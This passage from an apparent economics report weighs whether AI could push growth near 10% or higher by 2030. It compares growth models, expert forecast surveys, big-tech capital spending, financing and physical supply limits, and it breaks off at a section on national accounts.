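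Coey's more serious objection is that AI might change numbers that Jones and Tonetti treat as permanent, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, it might help scientists combine old results or choose better experiments. Suppose research spending had to grow by only 2%, instead of 3%, to expand the stock of ideas by 1%. Φ in the simulation based on private business would then rise by half, from 0.95 to about 1.4, and a path that was heading for steady growth would explode. By a rule of thumb in Jones and Tonetti's appendix, the explosion would come after about 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.02) years, or roughly 120. Coey's objection could therefore overturn the model's long-run result, but it would barely change the next five years.

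Bayesian Investor's more immediate objection is that the data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that learns across many tasks could have affected them much. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, the slow growth that Jones and Tonetti project comes almost entirely from their low σ.

### The speed of automation matters most

The two simulations use the same value of σ, but the economy in one grows about three times as fast as in the other in 2030. They differ in how quickly machines improve and take over tasks, which suggests that σ alone does not determine growth.

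As a shortcut, automation adds the yearly automation rate divided by (1 − σ) to growth, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This assumes that machines are plentiful in the tasks they do and that the shares of income going to capital and labour stay steady. The formula holds for the way both GATE and Jones and Tonetti combine tasks.

| How fast machines take over people's remaining tasks | Added growth per year at σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Added growth per year at σ = 0.6 (GATE) |
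|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year (private business) | 2.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 4% a year (computers) | 5.7 points | 10 points |
| A third in three years | 19 points | 34 points |

Doubling σ raises the added growth by about three-quarters, while going from the slowest pace to the fastest raises it eightfold. The top row exaggerates the effect of σ, because any model has to match the growth that actually happened. When Jones and Tonetti redo their accounting with σ at 0.5, the contribution of everything except faster machines drops from −0.1% to −0.9% a year, which largely cancels the difference.

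The figures in the table overstate growth during a rapid change, because firms need time to build the machines. For the computer case, the shortcut gives growth of about 6%, including the improvement of people, while growth in the full simulation starts at 4.2%. If a third of the work moved from people to machines in three years, the gap would probably be larger.

Broad automation before 2030 would be much faster than anything in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. To take over a third of people's remaining tasks in three years, machines would need to take over about 13% of those left each year, over seven times the pace for private business and three times the pace for computers. At their starting speeds, the two simulations would need about 24 years and 10 years to automate a third of the tasks. This comparison treats every remaining task as equally important, which is only roughly right.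 Even so, the slow growth in their paper doesn't show that growth would be slow if AI took over a third of work by 2030. Their own formula gives close to 20% a year in that case, if the machines could be built in time.

Whether the last few tasks are automated affects growth only much later. Jones and Tonetti simulate three outcomes: machines eventually do everything, people always keep a few tasks, or the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the simulation based on private business, growth looks the same in all three for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything, but if people keep some tasks it slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* says in its abstract that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". That is true of a lasting acceleration, but a temporary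 burst requires only that many tasks be automated quickly.

Growth can stay below 10% a year even without weak links. Sytsma (2025), in the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, leaves them out and compares a "Tool World", in which AI only helps people work, with an "Agent World", in which AI agents can replace people in any job and in research. In production, each agent does the work of one to ten people. Across 1,000 simulations calibrated to the United States, growth from 2025 to 2045 averages 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, where the median is 4.6%. By 2045, GDP in Agent World is about 3.6 times as large on average.

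Part of that difference follows from the set-up, as Sytsma acknowledges, because Tool World depends on the growth of the human population and Agent World doesn't. In most simulations, Agent World begins to pull ahead of Tool World only after 10 to 15 years, even though agents can do everything. The delay comes from the limited supply of agents. Sytsma varies spending on computing hardware from 0.3% to 10% of GDP, and the number of agents that a unit of computing can run by a factor of a thousand. The number of agents per unit of computing explains more of the difference in growth between the two worlds than any other factor, and the spending rate is also among the most important. Large benefits from AI research appear only when agents make up over 90% of researchers.

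GATE's planner starts by spending about a fifth of world output on AI. As a share of GDP, that is at least twice the top of Sytsma's range, which probably explains why growth picks up so much sooner in GATE even though the model has weak links. Sytsma's figures could be too low if the cost of running agents falls faster than he assumes. They could be too high because he assumes a smooth transition and does not explicitly limit the supply of electricity.

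### When automated research could cause an explosion

If the speed of automation matters most, the research loop could be decisive, because it might supply that speed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study a network of research fields linked by two feedback loops. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive (the technological loop), and higher output funds more research in every field (the economic loop). In their model, growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

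Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in technology leads to a further 0.7% through better research tools. The next round adds 0.49%, and the rounds shrink until the total gain reaches about 3.3%. Now suppose the higher output also funds research that adds another 0.5%. Each 1% improvement then leads to 1.2% in the next round and 1.44% in the one after, and the improvements keep growing. Neither loop is strong enough to cause this alone, but together they pass the threshold of one, as Φ does in Jones and Tonetti's model.

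In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The table above helps explain why. A low σ limits what a fixed set of automated tasks can add, but it can't cap growth while machines keep taking over new tasks quickly.

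The weakest assumption is full automation of software research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that a common way of modelling AI research implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Better efficiency works like a larger population of AI researchers, which may still be unable to do the hardest parts of the research.

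AI companies report that AI already speeds up their own research. This is evidence of a feedback loop, but people are still involved, and the research is far from fully automated. If software research became fully automated at the end of 2027, the simulation's six years would run to the end of 2033.

### What the models imply for 2027–2030

| Model | Growth it implies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default | 23% in 2027 (world) | About a fifth of world output went into AI from 2025 |
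| GATE, three frictions | 12% (world) | AI can do 40% of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | Slightly above 2% per person | Automation continues at its past pace |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | 6–7% per person in 2030 | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
| Sytsma, Agent World | Usually close to Tool World's 2% | Agents are still too few to matter much |
| Davidson and colleagues | Infinite within six years | Software research is fully automatic and other research 5% automatic |

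The simulation based on computers is the most useful guide to a fast but familiar path, though US income per person has grown more slowly since 2020 than the 4.2% a year it projected. Its 6–7% growth rate for 2030 is therefore better read as what might follow a decade of machines improving at the simulated pace.

For growth to reach 10% before 2030, machines would have to take over about 7% of people's remaining tasks every year if σ is 0.3, or about 4% if σ is 0.6. Even the lower rate is more than twice the recent pace for private business, and investment in chips and buildings would have to keep up. For 30% growth, the rates would be 21% and 12%. Growth that fast before 2030 would require both that AI spread unusually quickly through ordinary firms and that machines become able to do a large share of physical work, which is much further off.

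## What do economists and forecasters expect by 2030?

Few economists expect growth close to 10% before 2030, even if AI improves very quickly. The most detailed evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI specialists worked at AI companies or on AI policy, and the superforecasters had a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median economist, AI specialist and superforecaster each expected US growth of 2.5% a year, and the median member of the public expected 2.4%.

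The economists' 2.5% forecast is slightly more optimistic than most. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that the researchers compared it with are between 1.9% and 2.1%.

Respondents spent about eight hours on average on the survey, so these are considered views, but only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. Only two of these economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and similarly prominent economists.

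### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

The researchers described three levels of AI at the end of 2030. AI counts as able to do something only if it is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay.

| Scenario | Software and office work | Research | Physical work | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Robots load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly | 38.6% |
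| Moderate | Does almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days | Runs laboratories with human assistants and makes steady improvements | Robots do the dishes in any US home as fast as most people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Matches or beats every freelance programmer, and runs companies like a highly competent chief executive | Finishes years of research in days, weeks or months | Robots do household chores anywhere in the world, faster than most people | 14.0% |

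Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, with a median of 10%, and a quarter of them gave it 20% or more. Superforecasters averaged 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

Everyone then forecast the growth rate in each scenario. The median economist expected 2.0% a year in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one.

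| Group | Growth 2025–2029, overall forecast | Growth 2025–2029, rapid scenario | Growth 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The median economist also saw a one-in-ten chance of growth above 5.5% before 2030 in the rapid scenario. About 23% of economists and 36% of AI specialists gave a central forecast of 5% or more for that scenario.

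### Why they expect modest growth from very capable AI

Timing is part of the explanation. These figures are averages for 2025 to 2029, though people often describe them as forecasts for 2030. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so AI could reach the rapid scenario after the forecast period ends. The averages would also hide a late surge in growth. If the economy grew by 2.5% a year through 2028 and by 10% in 2029, the five-year average would be only 4.0%.

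Adoption matters more, because the researchers told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into a business could delay its use. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. AI does much less of the work when it helps a person for an hour than when it takes over that hour of work. The economists were therefore imagining a world in which AI could do most work but did far less than a third of it, so their 3.3% is not a forecast of growth under broad automation.

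*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, describes the reasons economists gave for their forecasts. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they became available, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. They also expected trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration to hold growth back. Several doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none has. Some thought very rapid progress could itself reduce output, through social unrest or large numbers of people leaving work. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050.

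These arguments are convincing for the years before 2030 but weaker for the late 2040s. By then firms would have had fifteen years or more to adopt AI that outperforms people at most work, yet the median economist expected only 3.5% growth, 1.5 points more than in the slow scenario. Under the formula shared by GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, an extra 1.5 points requires machines to take over only about one more percentage point of people's remaining tasks each year. Machines have been taking over about 1.7% of those tasks a year in private business. An increase of more than one point seems likely with such capable robots and software, unless people choose not to use them.

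Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have anchored on the past, since the survey displayed historical growth prominently beside each question.

### Published forecasts

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth vary far more than the survey's medians. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen from 2023 to 2025. Ten are no higher than 1.5 percentage points a year, and the lowest is Acemoglu's 0.07. Two are between 2 and 3 points. The Bank for International Settlements produced one of these by assuming that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 points and modeling the effect on GDP. The other two estimates are 18% a year, from Korinek and Suh, and 30%, from GATE.

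The low estimates share many of their inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The International Monetary Fund's estimate of 0.2 points for Europe uses Acemoglu's formula and his figures for exposure, adoption and savings. The European Central Bank's estimate of 0.29 uses the same formula. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of 0.15 also uses his figure of 23% for the share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable to use. If that figure is too low, several of these forecasts are too low as well.

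The figures also measure different things. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points refers to labour productivity in the decade after most businesses adopt AI, so it isn't a forecast for any particular year. Other entries refer to total factor productivity, GDP or world output.

Korinek and Suh get 18% by assuming that AI will be able to do every task within twenty years. In their model, tasks differ in how much computing they require, and AI takes over harder ones as computing power grows. The high forecasts in Cunningham's list therefore assume far more capable AI than the low ones do.

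### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded from his comparison that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues concluded from their survey that the opposite is true.

Two invented forecasters illustrate the method. The first gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth in it and 2% otherwise, which makes the overall forecast 4.4%. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth in it and 2.4% otherwise, which makes the overall forecast about 2.8%. If the second forecaster accepted the 40% chance and changed nothing else, the overall forecast would rise to 3.8%. That would close about two-thirds of the gap, so the two disagree mainly about how likely rapid AI progress is.

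Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029. Disagreement over which scenario was likely accounted for 0.3%, and disagreement over growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%. The remaining 84% or so came from each economist's own uncertainty. Economists who assigned a higher probability to rapid AI progress expected slightly higher growth overall (2.6% against 2.2%), but they did not expect higher growth within the rapid scenario.

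A second panel supports this result. In February 2026 the researchers put a shorter version of the questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group that answers regular surveys about AI. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the main survey's figure, but expected the same 2.5% growth. The panel's computer scientists expected 5% growth in the rapid scenario, more than any other group.

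The survey's result depends on who took part. The median economist thinks rapid progress would add only 0.7 percentage points to growth compared with moderate progress, so moving 30 percentage points of probability from the moderate scenario to the rapid one raises the overall forecast by 0.2 points. The same shift would raise the forecast far more for someone who expects 15% growth in the rapid scenario, but the survey included few such people, and the researchers capped growth at 10% when they pooled the answers. They also acknowledge that two people could both choose the rapid scenario while picturing somewhat different AI, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics.

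Both conclusions can be right because they describe different comparisons. Published forecasts differ partly because forecasters assume very different levels of AI capability. When the survey fixed that level, most economists still expected modest growth, and those who disagreed did so over economics. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) divides the dispute into three questions: whether AI can learn work that has no clear measure of success, how quickly institutions will let firms use it, and whether it can automate research. Only the first is purely about AI. Karger and colleagues' respondents mostly argued about the second, while forecasters who expect explosive growth rely heavily on AI automating research.

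### Who expects much faster growth

Predictions of double-digit growth are common among people who work on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s, which OODA Loop takes to mean growth of 100% a year.

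Amodei and Douglas work for a company that benefits when investors believe such predictions, but forecasters with less at stake have made them too. Bayesian Investor, who took part in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, predicted 32% annual growth between 2030 and 2050, with a one-in-ten chance that it would be below 11%. This forecast was based partly on Robin Hanson's model of economic history as a series of phases, each growing at its own steady rate. The median economist and the median superforecaster both predicted 2.5%. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts most often cited AI-driven breakthroughs in science and technology, which they expected to outweigh problems such as an ageing population.

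Most of these predictions are about the 2030s or later, so they conflict less with the survey's forecasts for 2025–2029 than they appear to. The two sides differ far more about the 2040s than about 2028. Korinek and Suh allow twenty years for full automation. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, because he thinks growth that fast is further away than the model implies.

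### How recent AI forecasts have turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts of AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

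In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution by its AI to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

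Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most of the median forecasts it examined were close to the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 82% against a forecast of 62%.

Todd's results are a good reason to give the rapid scenario a probability above 14%, at least for work done on a computer. Superforecasters gave it the lowest probability of any group in the survey, and they had the worst forecasting record in his comparison. But the scenarios also require very capable robots, and faster progress in mathematics is weak evidence about how quickly robots will become able to do physical work such as plumbing.

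Giving the rapid scenario a higher probability would hardly change the economists' growth forecast. Weighting the three scenarios by their average probabilities gives 2.5%, which matches the overall forecast the economists gave separately. If the rapid scenario had a 50% chance and the other two shared the rest in their original proportions, the result would be 2.8%. A forecast of 10% would require a different view of how capable AI affects the economy, and benchmark scores can't show whether that view is correct.

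Revenue is more relevant, since it shows that customers are paying. The $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if customers gained three dollars for every dollar they spent, the benefit would be about 1% of GDP. But the rapid growth in revenue suggests that adoption, the obstacle economists mention most, may be happening faster than they assumed. According to Todd, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected AI to assist with about 10% of working hours in 2030. If the two measures are comparable, usage had already passed half that level before the survey ended.

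Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is only weak evidence for the economists' view of the years to 2030, because most people who predict explosive growth didn't expect it by 2026 either.

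## How much investment would follow?

Spending on chips, data centres and power plants would have to rise before AI could take over a large share of work, because companies must train a model before anyone can use it, and every running copy needs hardware. Building in a hurry costs extra, so a company that expects heavy use in 2030 has good reason to start years earlier. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, describes a similar sequence for earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy. Those technologies improved and got cheaper, then firms invested in them and adopted them, and measurable productivity gains came later.

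### What a year is worth

Employers worldwide pay workers about $50 trillion a year. Anyone who could supply machines to do all that work might earn much of that money, so being able to do it even slightly sooner would be worth a great deal.

Suppose AI will eventually do all paid work, and that extra spending today would make this happen one year earlier. The investors gain one additional year of income. If that year is ten years away and they want a return of 8% a year, $50 trillion then is worth 50 ÷ 1.08^10, or about $23 trillion, today. But the spending might not work, and competition would pass much of the gain on to customers. So:

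value today = yearly pay × years gained × probability of success × share captured ÷ (1 + return)^(years until the gain)

With a 20% chance of success and a 10% share after the cost of running the machines, the investors should be willing to spend at most about $460 billion to bring automation forward by a year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value today |
|---|---|
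| None | $460 billion |
| Investors capture the whole gain | $4.6 trillion |
| The chance of success is 5% | $120 billion |
| Investors want 15% a year | $250 billion |
| AI can do only a third of the work | $150 billion |
| Spending gains three months, not a year | $120 billion |

Current wages are a better guide to what investors could earn from automation than to what society would gain. Society gains only if people and machines together produce more than before, but that extra output could eventually be worth far more than current wages.

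### GATE's investment results

GATE's planner invests on behalf of everyone, so it counts the whole gain. Potlogea and Ho report that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. By comparison, all private investment in the United States, including houses and aircraft, was about 18% of the country's GDP that year, based on figures in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

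The planner moves some of this money from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres. In its introduction to *GATE*, Epoch AI says that investment in computing capacity could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025.

When Potlogea and Ho added a friction to GATE that lets AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, the $25 trillion of investment barely changed. That is surprising, since a smaller captured share cut the value tenfold in the example above. The likely reason is that this friction, as the *GATE* technical paper describes it, applies to the returns on research, so the planner still counts the full benefit of the chips it buys. When they also added investors' uncertainty about how far automation can go, investment fell to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion.

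Actual spending by the four largest investors in 2025 was about a sixtieth of $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations and say they can't tell which matters most:

- Investors may expect regulation to slow adoption, or governments to tax unusually high profits from AI.
- Nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work, which needs robots as well as computing.
- People tend to avoid bets with unknown odds, to assume the future will resemble the past, and to do what other investors do.
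- The model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

Ordinary caution could account for most of the gap, because the reasons for it multiply together. Suppose AI without robots could do only the half of paid work that Jones and Tonetti count as cognitive, the chance of success were one in five, and investors kept a tenth of the gain. None of these assumptions is extreme, yet together they would cut investors' expected reward to 1% of what the planner counts. This is not an estimate of the right amount to spend, because spending doesn't change in proportion to the reward, as Potlogea and Ho's own test shows.

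Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harms AI development could cause. This evidence is weak because the same simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI warns in its documentation for GATE that the model is much better at describing general patterns than at producing numbers, and that the software that solves it can make errors for some settings. The relevant pattern is that investment comes long before output, and events since 2025 fit it.

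### What companies are spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on long-lived assets in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). As of October 2026, they planned to spend $720–740 billion that year (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

| Company | Spent, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
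|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total for July to September was 84% higher than a year earlier, and the companies have told investors to expect more spending in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend $1 trillion that year. Wachter and Wachter, who also count the software and cloud company Oracle, estimate $1.09 trillion for the five.

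Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only about two-thirds of what it spent between July and September. But Soto and colleagues point out that these companies increasingly lease data centres that others have built, so their own capital spending could understate the build-out by a growing amount. Smaller companies also add to the build-out. The AI developer xAI and four specialist data-centre operators spent about $38 billion in 2025, by Wachter and Wachter's count. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, on the Ukrainian site Finance.ua. That is more than any of the four big technology companies plans to spend in 2026.

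Capital spending by the five large companies was 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and 1.2% in 2025, and on their forecasts will reach 2.4% in 2026. Wachter and Wachter report that telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, when telephone and cable companies were laying the networks for the internet. The comparison is rough, because the recent figures include spending outside the United States and the older one leaves out the computers and software that firms were buying. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that the spending adds less to US GDP than its size suggests, because much of the hardware is imported.

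The five companies have also signed contracts committing them to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, such as equipment, construction and energy. Alphabet has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed over $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years.

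Adding these commitments to capital spending would double-count those that become capital spending when the equipment arrives. Bloomberg's total also includes content licences and Meta's consumer gadgets. A Wall Street Journal count of nine companies, described in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* on the Greek site Newsbeast, came to a similar $3 trillion, compared with about $600 billion of capital spending over the previous twelve months.

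### What the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter use companies' investment to infer how much more productive the companies think AI has become. In their model, a company keeps adding equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover wear and the return its investors require. When AI becomes more productive, existing data centres earn more than that, so the company expands until the extra capacity brings the return back down. Productivity in the AI sector would have to be about 2.7 times as high as before to justify the spending they estimate for 2027.

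That alone would raise GDP by about 5% by 2030, far more than Acemoglu's 0.7% gain in total factor productivity over ten years. Wachter and Wachter also allow for two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. If both happened, GDP would be 58% higher.

The 5% reflects companies' beliefs, which can be wrong. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* notes that the method overstates the productivity gain if companies are overbuilding, or if each is spending to shut out rivals in a market where the winner takes nearly everything. The method could also understate the gain if companies want to build more but can't get the chips, because their spending would then reflect only part of what they expect.

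To return 10% a year to investors, the assets bought with the four companies' $730 billion of spending in 2026 would have to earn about $140 billion a year after running costs for the first six years. This assumes that all four companies divide their spending as Alphabet divides its spending on technical infrastructure, with about 65% going on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres. Alphabet says data centres last between seven and 40 years, and the calculation uses 20. Spending $1.1 trillion in 2027 would add another $210 billion a year.

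Only part of the $100 billion in annual revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic reaches the companies that own the data centres. Those companies also earn money from AI through their cloud services, advertising and software. Amazon's cloud revenue was $46 billion between July and September, 39% more than a year earlier, according to Finance.ua. Demand is growing fast, but it has to keep doing so for several years to pay for what the companies are building now.

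### How companies pay for it

Until recently, the large technology companies could pay for data centres out of what their other businesses earned. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow (cash generated minus capital spending) of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in, by a combined $45 billion, while Microsoft had $19 billion left over.

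Borrowing fills part of the gap. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that the five companies, including Oracle, sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. Borrowing on that scale could push up bond yields. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, with the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supporting Meta's sale.

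Companies can also get others to pay upfront. Meta has agreed to fund a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Oracle was the first of the large companies to run out of free cash flow because of AI. It now plans to rely more on supplier financing and advance payments from customers, IT之家 reports, and expects to have positive free cash flow again by 2028.

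Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, sees these arrangements as signs of a bubble near its end. He argues that important AI companies can't recover their rising costs, that a price war is developing, and that private lenders have put too much money into data centres and software firms. His warning applies more to outside lenders and AI developers than to the largest companies. A lender whose only security is a half-built data centre is more vulnerable. Seven big technology and chip companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, earned a combined $142 billion in profit between July and September, according to LaC News24, so they could slow their investment without failing.

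In 2027, the large companies' capital spending seems likely to overtake the cash their businesses generate. Bank of America estimates that they will spend $1,163 billion that year and have free cash flow of about −$163 billion. Their businesses would therefore generate roughly $1 trillion, and lenders or shareholders would have to fund any capital spending beyond that.

### Physical limits

Investment depends on how much equipment manufacturers can produce. A specialised factory process called advanced packaging joins AI chips to stacks of very fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory. Soto and colleagues write that this memory is becoming a binding constraint as models grow. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production and make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the broader category to which it belongs.

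The International Energy Agency (IEA) says that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). It expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, twice as much as in 2025, and AI to account for about three-quarters of the increase. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency expects that some will never go ahead.

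These limits have already reduced spending. Microsoft invested $45 billion between July and September instead of the more than $50 billion it had expected, because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The company then cut $5 billion from its plan for the year. Oracle has 7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity to deliver over the next few years. One gigawatt can power about 750,000 American homes.

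Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, was more optimistic. It found no clear obstacle in chips, electricity or data to existing trends continuing until 2030, and considered investors' willingness to pay the largest uncertainty. It expected power to be difficult, since the largest training runs would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants produce, if they kept growing at the same pace. But developers can split a training run between several sites, and can build solar panels with batteries or off-grid gas generators. Epoch AI wrote this before the shortages of 2026, which make its confidence about chips look a little high.

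Skilled builders may be the hardest input to expand quickly. Data centres need electricians, pipefitters and cooling engineers, and an electrician's apprenticeship in the United States usually takes four or five years. AI without a body can't do this work, so a shortage of skilled labour could slow the build-out even if AI automates many other jobs.

### How high spending could go by 2030

Past growth in chip supply gives a rough upper guide to how fast investment could grow. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year, while performance per dollar was improving 1.3-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that spending was growing about 77% a year, almost exactly the pace of 2026. The table starts from $1.1 trillion in 2027 for the five large companies and assumes that US GDP grows 5% a year in current prices.

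| Growth in spending after 2027 | Spending in 2030 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.1 trillion | 3% |
| 20% a year | $1.9 trillion | 5% |
| 50% a year | $3.7 trillion | 10% |
| 77% a year | $6.1 trillion | 16% |

Even $6.1 trillion would be less than 5% of world output, compared with 15% in GATE once frictions are included. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted by Wachter and Wachter, has written of industry spending reaching "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", which would fit growth of about 50% a year or more. Older projections already look low. Deutsche Bank estimated in December 2025, according to the Richmond Fed, that data-centre spending may reach $4 trillion by 2030. If that is a cumulative total, the five companies would pass it in about 2029 even if their spending stopped growing after 2027.

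Which limit binds first depends on the returns on the investment. If returns disappointed, money would run short first, probably in 2027 or 2028, because the companies will by then depend on lenders. If returns were very high, lenders would probably keep lending and the companies would have more cash of their own, so the physical limits would matter most. Memory and packaging would probably be the tightest for the next year or two, because increasing their supply requires new factories, whereas a company that can't get a grid connection can install its own generators. Later, the main shortages would probably be of sites with enough power and of workers to build on them.

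High returns would also raise prices. If companies wanted more memory than factories could make, they would bid up its price, and spending could grow by 50% a year while the amount of computing they received grew much more slowly. The lower half of the table is therefore easier to reach when investment is measured in dollars than when it is measured in the quantity of equipment.

Large data centres usually take a year or more to build and equip, and new chip factories and power plants take longer. So most of the computing that could support broad automation before 2030 would have to come from projects that companies start by about 2028.

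## How do the national accounts record the AI building boom?

The capital spending that Amazon or Microsoft reports covers assets anywhere in the world, whoever made them, at the prices the company paid. BEA counts only assets that end up in the United States, subtracts what foreign factories produced, and removes price changes. As a result, the building boom added almost nothing to GDP growth in at least one recent quarter.

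### One chip and one data centre

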